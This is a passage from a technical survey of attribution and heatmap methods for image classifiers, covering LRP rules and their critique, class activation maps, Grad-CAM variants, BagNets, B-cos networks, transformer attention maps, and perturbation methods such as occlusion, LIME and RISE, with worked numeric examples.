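Ancona and colleagues describe DeepLIFT as a fast approximation of integrated gradients because it replaces the slope of each activation function with an average slope. But they found that the two methods give different results in recurrent networks that multiply signals together, and that DeepLIFT's results there were not meaningful.

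The Rescale rule can also miss inputs that cancel at a unit. A network can compute the smaller of two inputs as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). If x₁ goes from 0 to 1 and x₂ goes from 0 to 3, the ReLU outputs 0 both before and after the change. Its multiplier is therefore 0, and the rule gives all the credit to x₁ and none to x₂.

The RevealCancel rule considers the positive and negative changes separately. At this ReLU, x₁ adds 1 and x₂ subtracts 3. If the positive change comes first, it raises the ReLU's output by 1, but if it comes after the negative change, it has no effect on the output. RevealCancel averages over the two orders, assigning +0.5 to the positive change and −0.5 to the negative change. The network subtracts the ReLU's output, so x₁ gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and x₂ gets 0.5. Shapley values give the same split because they also average over orders. RevealCancel applies this averaging to two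 groups of inputs at one unit.

### When only positive contributions count

Rules that keep only positive contributions produce clean heatmaps. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) argue that these maps hardly depend on the network's later layers, which distinguish the classes.

This happens because such a rule multiplies relevance by a matrix of non-negative shares at every layer. Over many layers, the columns of the product of these matrices become nearly proportional to one another, so the final pattern of relevance depends less and less on the starting one.

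Suppose every layer has a left and a right unit. The left unit always passes 70 per cent of its relevance to the left unit below and 30 per cent to the right one, while the right unit always passes 40 per cent to the left and 60 per cent to the right. After five layers, the left unit has 57.2 per cent of the relevance if it all started on the left and 57.0 per cent if it all started on the right, so almost all the information from the upper layers about the class has been lost.

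In a real network, the shares differ from layer to layer and depend on the image, so the heatmap still follows the shapes in the picture and can look convincing. Negative shares can prevent this convergence, because differences can then cancel or grow instead of always averaging out.

Sixt and colleagues found the problem in deep Taylor decomposition, the alpha-beta rule, guided backpropagation and the deconvnet, among others. The problem does not affect methods that use the true gradient or methods that use only the network's outputs. The basic LRP rule is therefore unaffected in a ReLU network, where it equals gradient times input. Of the methods they tested that modify the backward pass, only DeepLIFT produced maps that still depended on the later layers.

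Other researchers had already noticed that some LRP maps barely changed with the class, and proposed using different rules in different layers. A common mixture uses the basic or epsilon rule near the output and the gamma or alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers below. The upper layers then keep the evidence against the class, and relevance passes through fewer layers that average it out. In the example above, two averaging layers instead of five would leave a difference of 9 percentage points between the two starting positions.

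This reply works around the criticism without disputing it. Mixed rules can make the maps depend more on the class, but the choice of where to switch rules has no derivation, and researchers have often tuned it on benchmarks. A mixed map also has no single definition that applies to every layer.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) suggests reading these maps as a picture of the input information the network uses, instead of as scores for the inputs. That would explain why the maps show recognisable objects, but it would also mean that their values are not attributions.

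### Attention and normalization

Transformers contain two operations that break conservation. An attention layer takes a weighted average of numbers called values, one set from every patch. It computes the weights by comparing a "query" from one patch with a "key" from another and applying a softmax to the results. The output therefore depends on the weights multiplied by the values, and both depend on the image.

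Suppose an attention weight of 2 multiplies a value of 3, giving 6 (real attention weights are at most 1). Gradient times input assigns 6 to each factor, for a total of 12, which is twice the product. The simplest fix, proposed by Ali and colleagues in 2022, is to treat the attention weight as a constant, so that the value gets all 6. The map then shows what the network took from each patch, but not why it attended to that patch.

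AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues proposed in 2024, also passes relevance back through the attention weights. It divides the relevance of the product equally between the two factors, 3 each in the example, and continues through the softmax to the queries and keys.

Layer normalization subtracts the average of a patch's features from each feature, then divides by the features' standard deviation. If a patch has only two features, 1 and 3, the outputs are −1 and 1. Any other pair with the larger number second gives the same outputs, so all the slopes are 0 and gradient times input loses all the relevance. With more features, gradient times input still adds up to 0 across the layer, because doubling every feature doesn't change the output. Treating the standard deviation as fixed makes the operation a weighted sum, which the usual rules can handle.

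According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), LRP passes a unit's relevance through the activation function unchanged. Software can compute such a method by multiplying the input by a modified gradient, as *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) does, so it takes only one backward pass.

### Backward methods from 2026

In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of fixed weights to a whole vision transformer. They write each layer as a linear map L(X) that depends on the input X, plus a bias. By the product rule, the layer's gradient is the sum of the map itself and a term for how the map changes with X. DAVE drops the second term because it can fluctuate strongly between nearly identical images. Multiplying what is left by the image gives the same result as the basic LRP rule with the attention weights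 and standard deviations fixed.

This still leaves a grid pattern, because the transformer cuts the image into patches. DAVE therefore computes a map for each of 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image, rotates the maps back, and averages them. The grid doesn't rotate with the image, so it mostly averages out.

On the DeiT III model, DAVE scored 65.8 per cent on a test of whether the highest attribution falls on the object, against 53.8 per cent for AttnLRP. On a standard vision transformer, DAVE led by only 1.8 points. Wróbel and colleagues also removed pixels from lowest attribution to highest and found that the class probability fell most slowly with DAVE's maps. This second test gives better evidence about the network, because a network need not rely on the object to classify an image.

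For convolutional networks, Zimmermann and Loho get rid of cancellation by rewriting the network. They use the identity

$$\text{ReLU}(a - b) = \max(a, b) - b$$

to split a trained ReLU network into two networks with only non-negative weights, whose difference is the original score. Each half is convex, and its output never falls when one of its inputs rises. If a unit receives 2 in favour and 3 against, the original network passes on only a 0. In the split network each half passes on a 3, so the amount of evidence against is still there, although the 2 is lost.

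SplitLRP applies the epsilon rule to this pair of networks. It starts from the positive half's output, so its relevance adds up to that output instead of the class score. On VGG-16, the highest attribution fell on the object in 87 per cent of images, against 68 per cent for the better of two versions of the gamma rule. But when Zimmermann and Loho deleted pixels in order of SplitLRP's attribution, the class score fell less than when they deleted pixels at random. SplitLRP's coarse maps may be part of the reason, since another coarse method also did worse than random.

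Using only positive weights could also bring back the problem Sixt and colleagues found. Zimmermann and Loho's related gradient method has a setting that ranges from the original gradient to the pure split. At the pure split, the maps barely reacted to noise in the image, and their highest point fell on the object only 40 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent at an intermediate setting. These results are consistent with the maps converging, although the experiment did not test for that directly.

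*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the backward pass as a game in which two players travel from the score towards the pixels. At each unit, the player whose turn it is decides whether to stop and, if not, which input to visit next. A negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. A pixel's attribution is the total weight of the paths that reach it on one player's turn, minus the total for the other player. With the right payoffs, optimal play gives the gradient in one version of the game and the alpha-beta rule in another.

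The game also suggests new rules. One of them raises each contribution to the power 1/τ, where τ is a "temperature", before dividing the relevance. Contributions of 4 and 2 normally get about 67 and 33 per cent of the relevance, but at τ = 0.5 they get 80 and 20 per cent. A lower temperature therefore concentrates the map on the strongest routes.

In a test with 565 images and a vision transformer, the best version of the new rule placed 71 per cent of its attribution on the object, as outlined by people, while AttnLRP and the gamma rule each placed 64 per cent. But AttnLRP was better than the new rule at identifying the pixels the network needed, which the researchers tested by deleting the highest-ranked pixels and measuring how far the score fell.

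The researchers also replaced the transformer's weights with random ones. The alpha-beta maps kept a rank correlation of 0.45 with the originals, the highest of all the methods. This supports Sixt and colleagues' criticism with evidence from a newer type of network. The routes through the network had changed almost completely, but summing them at the pixels hid most of the change.

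## Class activation maps and networks that sum over image regions

LRP needs rules for dividing the score because a deep network as a whole is not additive. But the last step of many networks is additive, so if a coarse picture is enough, one can read the evidence from the last feature maps without choosing a rule.

### The class activation map

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks that end in global average pooling, which replaces each of the last feature maps with its average. A linear layer then multiplies the averages by a set of weights for each class and adds them up. Write Aₖ(i) for the response of feature map k at position i, N for the number of positions, and w for the weights of class c. The score is then

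$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_k^c\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_i A_k(i) = b_c + \sum_i \Big[ \frac{1}{N} \sum_k w_k^c A_k(i) \Big].$$

The second form only reorders the sums, as with the histogram kernel for visual words. Each bracket is exactly one position's share of the score. The class activation map (CAM) displays the value of each bracket at its position.

For example, suppose the last layer has two feature maps of 2 by 2 positions, one for wheels and one for fur. The weights for "bus" are 2 and −1, and the constant is 0.

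| Position | Wheels | Fur | Share of the bus score |
|---|---|---|---|
| top left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| top right | 0 | 3 | (0 − 3)/4 = −0.75 |
| bottom left | 4 | 0 | (8 − 0)/4 = 2 |
| bottom right | 2 | 1 | (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75 |

The network computes the averages 1.5 and 1, which give a score of 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 1 = 2. The four shares also add up to 2. The map therefore divides the score among positions, as ExplainD's stacked bars divide it among named findings. The map's baseline has all the last feature maps at zero, which may not correspond to any real image. The map also shows only the net evidence at each position. For example, the 0.75 at the bottom right is the sum of 1 for the wheels and −0.25 for the fur.

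Software stretches the map to the size of the image. A map of 14 by 14 positions has one value for each 16-by-16-pixel block of a 224-by-224-pixel image, so the smooth outlines in published CAMs come from interpolation.

AlexNet and VGG, two popular networks of the time, did not end in average pooling, so Zhou and colleagues replaced their final layers and retrained the networks. This lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points in most cases. They also removed some layers from GoogLeNet to get a map of 14 by 14 positions instead of 7 by 7.

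On the ImageNet test for locating objects, the best CAM network failed on 42.9 per cent of images, compared with 46.4 per cent for Simonyan and colleagues' saliency map. A more elaborate way of choosing the boxes lowered the CAM network's failure rate to 37.1 per cent, close to the 34.2 per cent of an AlexNet trained on marked object locations. The evidence that the map reflects the network's score comes from the algebra rather than from this test.

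### The region behind each position

The sum is exact for positions in the last feature maps, but not for pixels. *PatchGuard* (2020) reports that each of these positions in ResNet-50, a widely used network, depends on a window of 483 by 483 pixels. The window is more than twice as wide as the usual input image, so a bright spot over a dog's head can depend on pixels anywhere in the picture.

*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) measured how far evidence spreads. Karjauv applied the linear layer of five trained networks to each position separately, which gives a predicted class for every position. In two networks that use attention, at least one position outside the box around the object predicted the object's class in 89 and 90 per cent of images. With the object covered, this happened in only 36 and 38 per cent. Most of the evidence in the background of these networks had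 therefore come from the object. The proportion fell less in three convolutional networks, where it was between a third and just over a half before the object was covered and between a quarter and a third afterwards.

A bright background in a CAM is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on the background. Covering the object and running the network again is a better test.

Averaging can also hide evidence for a small object. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, the best of the five networks was right for 23 per cent of images. But in 57 per cent, at least one position predicted the right class. This criterion is lenient, since only one position among dozens has to be right, but the result suggests that some of the errors come from averaging the evidence rather than from failing to detect it.

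### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended the map to networks without average pooling. Such networks have no single weight connecting a feature map to a class, so Grad-CAM uses the average slope of the class score over the feature map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(i)}, \qquad L_c(i) = \text{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A_k(i) \Big).$$

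The method has four steps:

1. Run the image through the network and choose a class.
2. Backpropagate from the class score to the last feature maps, and average the slopes over each map.
3. Add up the feature maps, weighted by these averages, and set negative totals to zero.
4. Stretch the result to the size of the image.

In the bus example, every slope is 2/4 = 0.5 for wheels and −1/4 = −0.25 for fur. Before the ReLU, Grad-CAM therefore gives 0, −0.75, 2 and 0.75, the same as CAM. The ReLU changes the −0.75 to 0, so the map adds up to 2.75 instead of 2 and no longer shows that the fur counted against a bus. Selvaraju and colleagues used the ReLU to show only features that support the class, and found that without it the maps sometimes highlighted other objects too.

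Grad-CAM needs no retraining and also works for networks that write captions or answer questions about images. On VGG-16 it located objects about as well as CAM, with a top-5 localization error of 46.4 per cent against 45.1. But CAM required a modified network that misclassified 33.4 per cent of images, while Grad-CAM worked with the original, which misclassified 30.4 per cent.

To add detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the enlarged map by the output of guided backpropagation and called the result Guided Grad-CAM. In a photo of a tiger cat beside a dog, it can show the cat's stripes and leave out the dog. But Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation hardly depends on the class, so Grad-CAM selects the region, and the stripes inside it may not be what the network used to recognise the cat.

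### Places the network did not use

Averaging the slopes is harmless if they are the same at every position, as they are after average pooling. Otherwise, averaging can move evidence to the wrong place. Draelos and Carin showed this in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) for networks that end in one linear layer with a separate weight for each position.

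Suppose such a network ignores fur and gives wheels a weight of 2 at the bottom right and 0 everywhere else. With the same feature maps as before, the score is 2 × 2 = 4, all of it from the bottom right. The average slope for wheels is 2/4 = 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the bottom right and 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the bottom left. The map is therefore brightest at the bottom left, which contributed nothing to the score.

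HiResCAM, Draelos and Carin's method, multiplies each response by its own slope and doesn't average:

$$H_c(i) = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(i)}\, A_k(i).$$

In the example, HiResCAM correctly gives 4 to the bottom right and 0 to the other positions. It is gradient times input, applied to the last feature maps instead of the pixels. If only one linear layer follows these maps, its values are the exact terms of the score, apart from the constant. With several layers after them, as in the original VGG, neither method has this guarantee.

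Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on photographs, using modified versions of ResNet and DenseNet without the final average pooling. Crowd workers judged Grad-CAM's highlights to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object for most classes. On the ResNet, Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with the objects' outlines (31.8 against 29.1 per cent). A user choosing by eye would therefore probably prefer Grad-CAM, even though its explanations are less accurate. In chest CT scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for two lung findings, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

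The criticism does not apply to the standard ResNet and DenseNet, which end in average pooling and one linear layer. In these networks, all three methods give the same map at the last convolutional layer, apart from scale and the ReLU. HiResCAM's guarantee applies to positions in that layer, each of which may draw on most of the image, so it does not identify the pixels that the network used.

### Other weights for the feature maps

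Slopes can also be misleading when the score is saturated. Several methods therefore keep Grad-CAM's weighted sum but get the weights in other ways, which Jung and Oh (2021), in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, compare:

- Score-CAM uses each feature map as a mask on the image, runs the network on the masked image, and takes the resulting score as the weight.
- Ablation-CAM sets one feature map to zero and takes the relative fall in the score as its weight.
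- SHAP-CAM uses each feature map's Shapley value as its weight.
- LIFT-CAM, Jung and Oh's faster version of SHAP-CAM, approximates the Shapley values with DeepLIFT in one backward pass.

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM need a separate run for every feature map, and a network often has hundreds.

The Shapley values of the feature maps add up to the difference between the score and what it would be if all the maps were zero, but the values in SHAP-CAM's heatmap don't. In the first bus example, where CAM is already exact, wheels have a Shapley value of 2 × 1.5 = 3 and fur has −1, which add up to the score of 2. SHAP-CAM multiplies the feature maps by these values, which gives 0, −3, 12 and 5 before the ReLU. These add up to 14 instead of 2 because the strength of the wheel responses is counted twice, in both the weight and the feature map.

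### BagNets

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) replaced most of the 3 by 3 filters in ResNet-50 with 1 by 1 filters. Each position in the last layer then depends only on a small patch of the image, which removes the uncertainty about which pixels influenced it. A linear layer gives every patch a score for each class, and the average over the patches is the class score. They called these networks BagNets because the networks, like a bag of visual words, ignore how the patches are arranged.

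The table gives the proportion of ImageNet images for which the correct label was among the network's five highest-scoring labels. The figures for AlexNet and VGG come from Zhou and colleagues, and the ResNet-50 figure comes from Karjauv.

| Network | Region behind each position | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 80.5% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 87.6% |
| AlexNet | not restricted | 80.5% |
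| VGG | not restricted | 88.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 483 × 483 pixels | 95.1% |

BagNet-33 is only a point behind VGG but 7.5 points behind ResNet-50. Some of the gap with ResNet-50 is probably due to better training, since Karjauv used a recent version of that network. BagNets are also slower, at 155 images per second against 570 for ResNet-50.

Researchers can trace a BagNet's classifications, including its errors, to particular patches. BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. One BagNet classified a picture of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple because of the green edges of some cucumber slices.

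The patches that matter to a BagNet also matter to other networks. Brendel and Bethge covered the 100 small squares that a heatmap ranked highest and measured the probability of the predicted class. For ResNet-50, this probability fell to 0.26 when the squares came from BagNet-17's heatmap, but only to 0.38 when they came from DeepLIFT, the best of four methods applied to ResNet-50 itself. This suggests that both networks rely on similar parts of the image. However, ResNet-50 may combine those parts differently, so the result does not make a BagNet's heatmap an explanation of ResNet-50.

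They also tested that by covering separate patches one at a time and then all together. In an additive model, the combined effect equals the sum of the individual effects. VGG-16 came close to this for patches more than about 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions between patches. A sum over regions would therefore describe VGG-16 fairly well and newer networks less well.

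Even a BagNet sums evidence only over patches, not over individual pixels. A deep network computes the score of each 33 by 33 patch from all 1,089 pixels together. The heatmap shows that a patch with fingers counts as evidence for a tench, but not whether this is due to the shape of the fingers, the colour of the skin or the green behind them.

### B-cos networks

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, designed a network whose score is a sum over the individual pixel values. They replaced the usual weighted sum in each unit with

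$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \lVert x \rVert\, |\cos\theta|^{B}\, \text{sgn}(\cos\theta) = |\cos\theta|^{B-1}\,(w \cdot x),$$

where the weights w are scaled to length 1 and θ is the angle between the weights and the input. With B = 1 this is an ordinary weighted sum. A larger B reduces the output of units whose weights point in a different direction from the input.

For example, an input of (3, 4) has length 5. With weights (1, 0), the cosine is 0.6 and the weighted sum is 3, so with B = 2 the output is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. A unit with weights (0.6, 0.8), which point in the same direction as the input, outputs the maximum of 5.

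For any given image, the factor |cos θ|ᴮ⁻¹ is just a number, so each layer multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on the image. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives a single matrix W(x), and the output for class c is

$$S_c(x) = \sum_i W_{ci}(x)\, x_i.$$

Each term is the attribution of one input value. A fixed constant added afterwards belongs to no pixel. A ReLU network without added constants can also be written this way, but its terms are gradient times input, which usually looks like noise. B-cos networks differ because a B-cos unit can produce a large output only if its weights resemble the input, so training pushes the weights towards patterns typical of the class. Böhle and colleagues drew the rows of W(x) as images, which showed recognisable parts of the objects.

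They also changed the network's input so that each pixel's colour has six values: red, green, blue, and 1 minus each of these. Black becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), so a black pixel can receive a nonzero attribution. The attributions still implicitly compare the image with a baseline of zero for all six values, but no colour has this representation.

Böhle and colleagues describe B-cos versions of VGG, ResNet, Inception and DenseNet as similar in accuracy to the originals on ImageNet. If so, the B-cos design reduces accuracy much less than limiting a network to small patches does.

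The attributions are the exact terms of the sum, but they leave out how the image determines the weights. In the example with weights (1, 0), the second input gets an attribution of 0 because its weight is 0. If it were 0 instead of 4, the input vector would point in the same direction as the weights and the output would be 3 instead of 1.8. The second input therefore lowered the output by 1.2, which its attribution does not reflect.

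### Attention maps in vision transformers

Many vision transformers classify images using an extra "class token" instead of averaging their patches at the end. This token is a list of numbers that collects information from the patches through attention and then goes to the linear layer. The attention weights from the token to the patches look like a ready-made heatmap because they are never negative and add up to 1.

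An attention weight measures only how much of a patch's value the network uses. Suppose one patch has a weight of 0.8 and a value that would add 0.1 to the cat score, while another has a weight of 0.2 and a value that would subtract 3. Their contributions are 0.08 and −0.6. The attention map highlights the first patch, although the second has a larger effect and lowers the cat score. The map would also be the same for "dog", because the weights don't depend on the class being explained.

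After the first layer, there is also the problem that every patch already contains information from other patches. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, follows this mixing through the layers. It averages the attention matrices A of a layer's parallel attention heads and combines the result with the identity matrix I, which stands for the information that a patch keeps:

$$\hat{A}_l = \tfrac{1}{2} A_l + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat{A}_L \cdots \hat{A}_2 \hat{A}_1.$$

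If the class token takes 0.3 of its information from patch 1 in the second layer, and patch 1 took 0.2 of its information from patch 2 in the first, this route adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to patch 2's score. Rollout still ignores the value vectors and the class being explained. It also multiplies non-negative matrices, so it may share the weakness that Sixt and colleagues found in some LRP rules.

In 2021, Chefer, Gur and Wolf made the map depend on the class. They multiply each attention weight's relevance, calculated with LRP, by the slope of the class score with respect to that weight. They set negative products to zero, average over the heads, add the identity matrix and multiply the layers' matrices together as in rollout. This separates a cat from a dog in the same picture. But the map omits evidence against the class, and its values do not add up to the class score, whereas they can with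 LRP rules that conserve relevance through attention.

*GCE-MIL* (2026) tested attention in a simpler setting, using classifiers for microscope slides. These classifiers cut a slide into patches and use attention once, to decide how much each patch counts in a weighted average. The paper reports that removing the patches with the most attention lowered the score by only 0.033, while removing a set chosen by its own method lowered it by 0.176. The difference remained when both sets contained about 5 per cent of the patches. Removing the most attended patches may have had little effect partly because other patches show the same kind of tissue, but high attention still did not identify the patches that the decision depended on.

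Attention maps can also resemble evidence maps. *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Disease Detection* (2025) combines a BagNet with a transformer to grade eye disease from photographs of the retina. The network produces a map of the evidence for each class along with its prediction, and in the examples shown, these maps correlated strongly with the attention maps. The two kinds of map could be compared only because the network computes evidence and attention separately.

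## Perturbation methods: covering parts of the image

The attention maps for microscope slides failed a simple test, because removing the highlighted patches barely changed the score. Perturbation methods make the heatmap itself by repeating this test on one part of the image after another. Most of them need only the classifier's output, so they work with any kind of network, but they have to run it from a few hundred to several hundred thousand times per image.

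### The sliding grey square

Besides the deconvnet, Zeiler and Fergus used a much simpler method, occlusion. They wanted to find out whether their network recognised the object in a photograph or only its surroundings. The method takes an image, a class and the size of a grey square:

1. Put the square in one corner of the image, run the network and record the probability of the class.
2. Move the square by a fixed step and repeat, until it has been everywhere.
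3. Draw the recorded probabilities as a map. The class depends most on the places where covering gives the lowest probability.

In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, covering side-by-side squares 16 pixels wide, one at a time, takes 196 runs of the classifier, plus one for the uncovered image. Moving the square in steps of 4 pixels takes 2,809 runs.

In Zeiler and Fergus's photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and the network predicted "tennis ball" instead. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to the lettering, but the classifier depended most on the wheel. A strong response inside the network therefore doesn't prove that the decision depends on it. Zeiler and Fergus show only three such photographs, too few to establish how often the network relies on the object.

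The square covers only one place at a time, so like INSITE it misses duplicated evidence, such as a car's second wheel.

### Prediction difference analysis

Covering part of an image with a grey square also adds a new object to the picture. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) instead filled the gap with samples of what might have been there. Their method, prediction difference analysis, builds on Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko's idea of averaging the prediction over a feature's possible values. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko chose those values without considering the other features, but a pixel's colour depends heavily on its neighbours, so Zintgraf and colleagues sample colours based on the surrounding pixels. They also remove patches instead of single pixels.

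For each patch w of 10 by 10 pixels, the method does the following:

1. Take the 14-by-14 patch around it. A statistical model of such patches (a multivariate normal distribution) gives the likely values of the inner pixels, given the outer ones.
2. Draw 10 fillings from this model, run the network on each, and average the probabilities of class c.
3. Compute the patch's weight of evidence, which is how far the log-odds of the class fall without it (with base-2 logarithms), and add it to every pixel in the patch.

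If replacing a patch lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the odds fall from 9 to 1.5, so the patch has a weight of log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. The method then gives each pixel the average weight of the patches that contain it.

A 224-pixel-wide image contains 46,225 such patches, so the method needs about 460,000 runs. On a graphics processor, one image took 20 minutes with AlexNet, 30 with GoogLeNet and 70 with VGG.

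For a photograph of a cockatoo, the face counted for the correct class and parts of the body counted against it. Zintgraf and colleagues think the network took the body as evidence for its second choice, a white wolf. They also compared maps of class scores with maps of probabilities. For an image of an elephant, the score maps for the three most likely kinds of elephant looked similar, while the probability maps highlighted the ears as the crucial difference. The probability maps mix in evidence about rival classes, which is useful here for explaining why the network chose one kind of elephant over another.

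The choice of samples also changed the maps. When Zintgraf and colleagues filled each gap with the same area of other photographs, the maps gave too much importance to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours. When they sampled the fill conditionally on the surrounding pixels, the maps concentrated on the object. With this method, a region gets a large attribution only if the network uses it and its content is hard to predict from the pixels around it.

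### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed covering many regions at once and fitting an additive model to the results. They called the method LIME, for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It takes an image, a class, a number of samples N and a limit K on the number of regions in the explanation:

1. Divide the image into superpixels.
2. Keep a random selection of superpixels, turn the others grey, and run the network. Do this N times.
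3. Weight each sample by its similarity to the original image.
4. Choose K superpixels with the lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero.
5. Fit the coefficients of these superpixels by weighted least squares.

The last step minimises

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - w \cdot z'\big)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

Here f(z) is the class probability for the sample z, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which superpixels are visible. D is the distance between the sample and the original image x, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The coefficients w are the attributions, one signed number per superpixel.

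Suppose a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph with the head and body visible, 0.6 with only the head, 0.2 with only the body and 0.1 with neither. The head adds 0.7 if the body is visible and 0.5 if it isn't. If all four samples have equal weight and the fit includes a constant, LIME gives the head the average, 0.6, and the body 0.2. If each missing region halves a sample's weight, the results are 0.63 and 0.23. The attributions therefore depend on σ, which the theory doesn't specify. One choice of weights gives Shapley values.

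Ribeiro and colleagues explained an Inception network's three most likely labels for one photograph, "electric guitar" (0.32), "acoustic guitar" (0.24) and "Labrador" (0.21). The guitar was acoustic, but the superpixels that supported "electric guitar" showed the fretboard, which makes the network's mistake understandable. Each explanation took about 10 minutes.

They also name two limits. No set of superpixels can explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", because the evidence is the tint of the whole picture. And no additive model will fit if, even for images close to the original, the combined effect of the superpixels isn't the sum of their separate effects. A user can check for this by measuring how well the fitted model predicts the network's outputs on the samples.

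The samples are random, so two runs can give different explanations of the same prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this because it weights the samples. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), however, argues that the fitting introduces uncertainty that users should not overlook.

### RISE

Superpixels follow the edges in an image, which may not match the regions a network uses. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, therefore gave each pixel its own number, and replaced the regression with an average:

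1. Make a small grid and switch each cell on with probability p.
2. Enlarge the grid smoothly to a little more than the size of the image, then crop it at a random offset to get a mask M with values from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply the image by the mask, which darkens the regions that are off, and run the network.
4. Repeat this N times and average the masks, each weighted by the class probability it produced.

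For pixel j, the result is

$$R_j \approx \frac{1}{N\, \mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_i)\, M_i(j),$$

where ⊙ multiplies the image and the mask pixel by pixel, and E[M] is the mask's average value. This estimates the average class probability over the masks that leave the pixel visible.

Petsiuk and colleagues use coarse, smooth masks because switching pixels off independently can change the output a lot for reasons unrelated to the image's content. There are also far too many possible pixel-by-pixel masks to sample well.

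In one photograph of several sheep, ResNet-50 also detected a cow. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep and the map for "sheep" highlighted the white ones. There may have been few black sheep in the training data.

The dog example shows how the numbers differ between methods:

| Method | Head | Body | Region the network ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering one region | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
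| LIME, equal weights | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| RISE, p = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

RISE gives an irrelevant region 0.45, the average over all four combinations. Subtracting 0.45 from the other two values and doubling the differences gives LIME's numbers, so both methods give the same information here. But zero has no special meaning on a RISE map, and the map can't show evidence against a class.

This probably explains an odd result in Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, which tested RISE on photographs of industrial products with small defects. RISE was good at ranking pixels in the defect above pixels near it, scoring 0.923 where chance is 0.5. Yet only 2.1 per cent of its positive attribution lay in the box around the defect, against 1.9 per cent for a random map.

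### Learned masks

Random masks waste most of their runs on uninteresting combinations. Fong and Vedaldi proposed in 2017 to learn the mask instead, by looking for the smallest deletion that destroys the class's output. Each pixel has a mask value m between 0 (fully blurred) and 1 (unchanged), and an optimiser minimises

$$\lambda \sum_i (1 - m_i) + f_c(x_m),$$

where x_m is the partly blurred image and f_c is the network's output for the class. The first term is the price of deleting pixels. The optimiser improves the mask step by step with the gradient, so the method needs access to the inside of the network.

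The penalty weight λ is hard to choose. If it is too high, the mask is too small to destroy the evidence, and if it is too low, the mask covers pixels that don't matter. Extremal perturbations, which Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi introduced in 2019, fix the area instead. The user chooses, for example, 10 per cent of the image, and the optimiser looks for the region of that size that gives the highest output when the rest is blurred.

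An optimiser has more freedom than a sliding square to find a pattern that merely confuses the network. Smooth masks reduce this risk because they can't change isolated pixels, but they blur the edges of the explanation.

### Sufficient and necessary regions

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) classifies Fong and Vedaldi's original method as a search for a set of features with a low output, and extremal perturbations as a search for a set with a high output. The first learns a mask to find a necessary region, without which the network can't keep its decision, while the second learns one to find a sufficient region, which preserves the decision when everything else is gone.

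Suppose an image contains two pieces of evidence, A and B:

| The decision requires | Smallest deletion that reverses it | Smallest region that preserves it |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | A and B | either one |
| A and B | either one | A and B |

If a picture shows two dogs and either is enough for the label "dog", a preserving mask may mark only one of them, even though the other is also relevant. When the network needs two parts of an image together, a deletion mask may mark only one, which is then not the network's full reason for the label. Neither kind of mask is an attribution in the sense of giving each pixel a share of the score.

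Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, look for sufficient regions with a method called SEAMS. It learns a mask M whose average can't exceed a budget α, and learns the budget too, by minimising

$$\lVert g(\tilde{x}) - g(x) \rVert^2 + 2\alpha.$$

Here g is the output the user wants to preserve, such as a class probability, x is the original image and x̃ is the masked image. Where the mask is 0, SEAMS replaces the image with a blend of two copies, one heavily blurred and the other rotated, swirled and recoloured. The blurred copy keeps the rough layout of the scene, and the distorted copy discourages masks that depend on colours and textures still visible in the blur. SEAMS also randomly crops, rotates and recolours the result before each run, so that a mask has to work under small changes.

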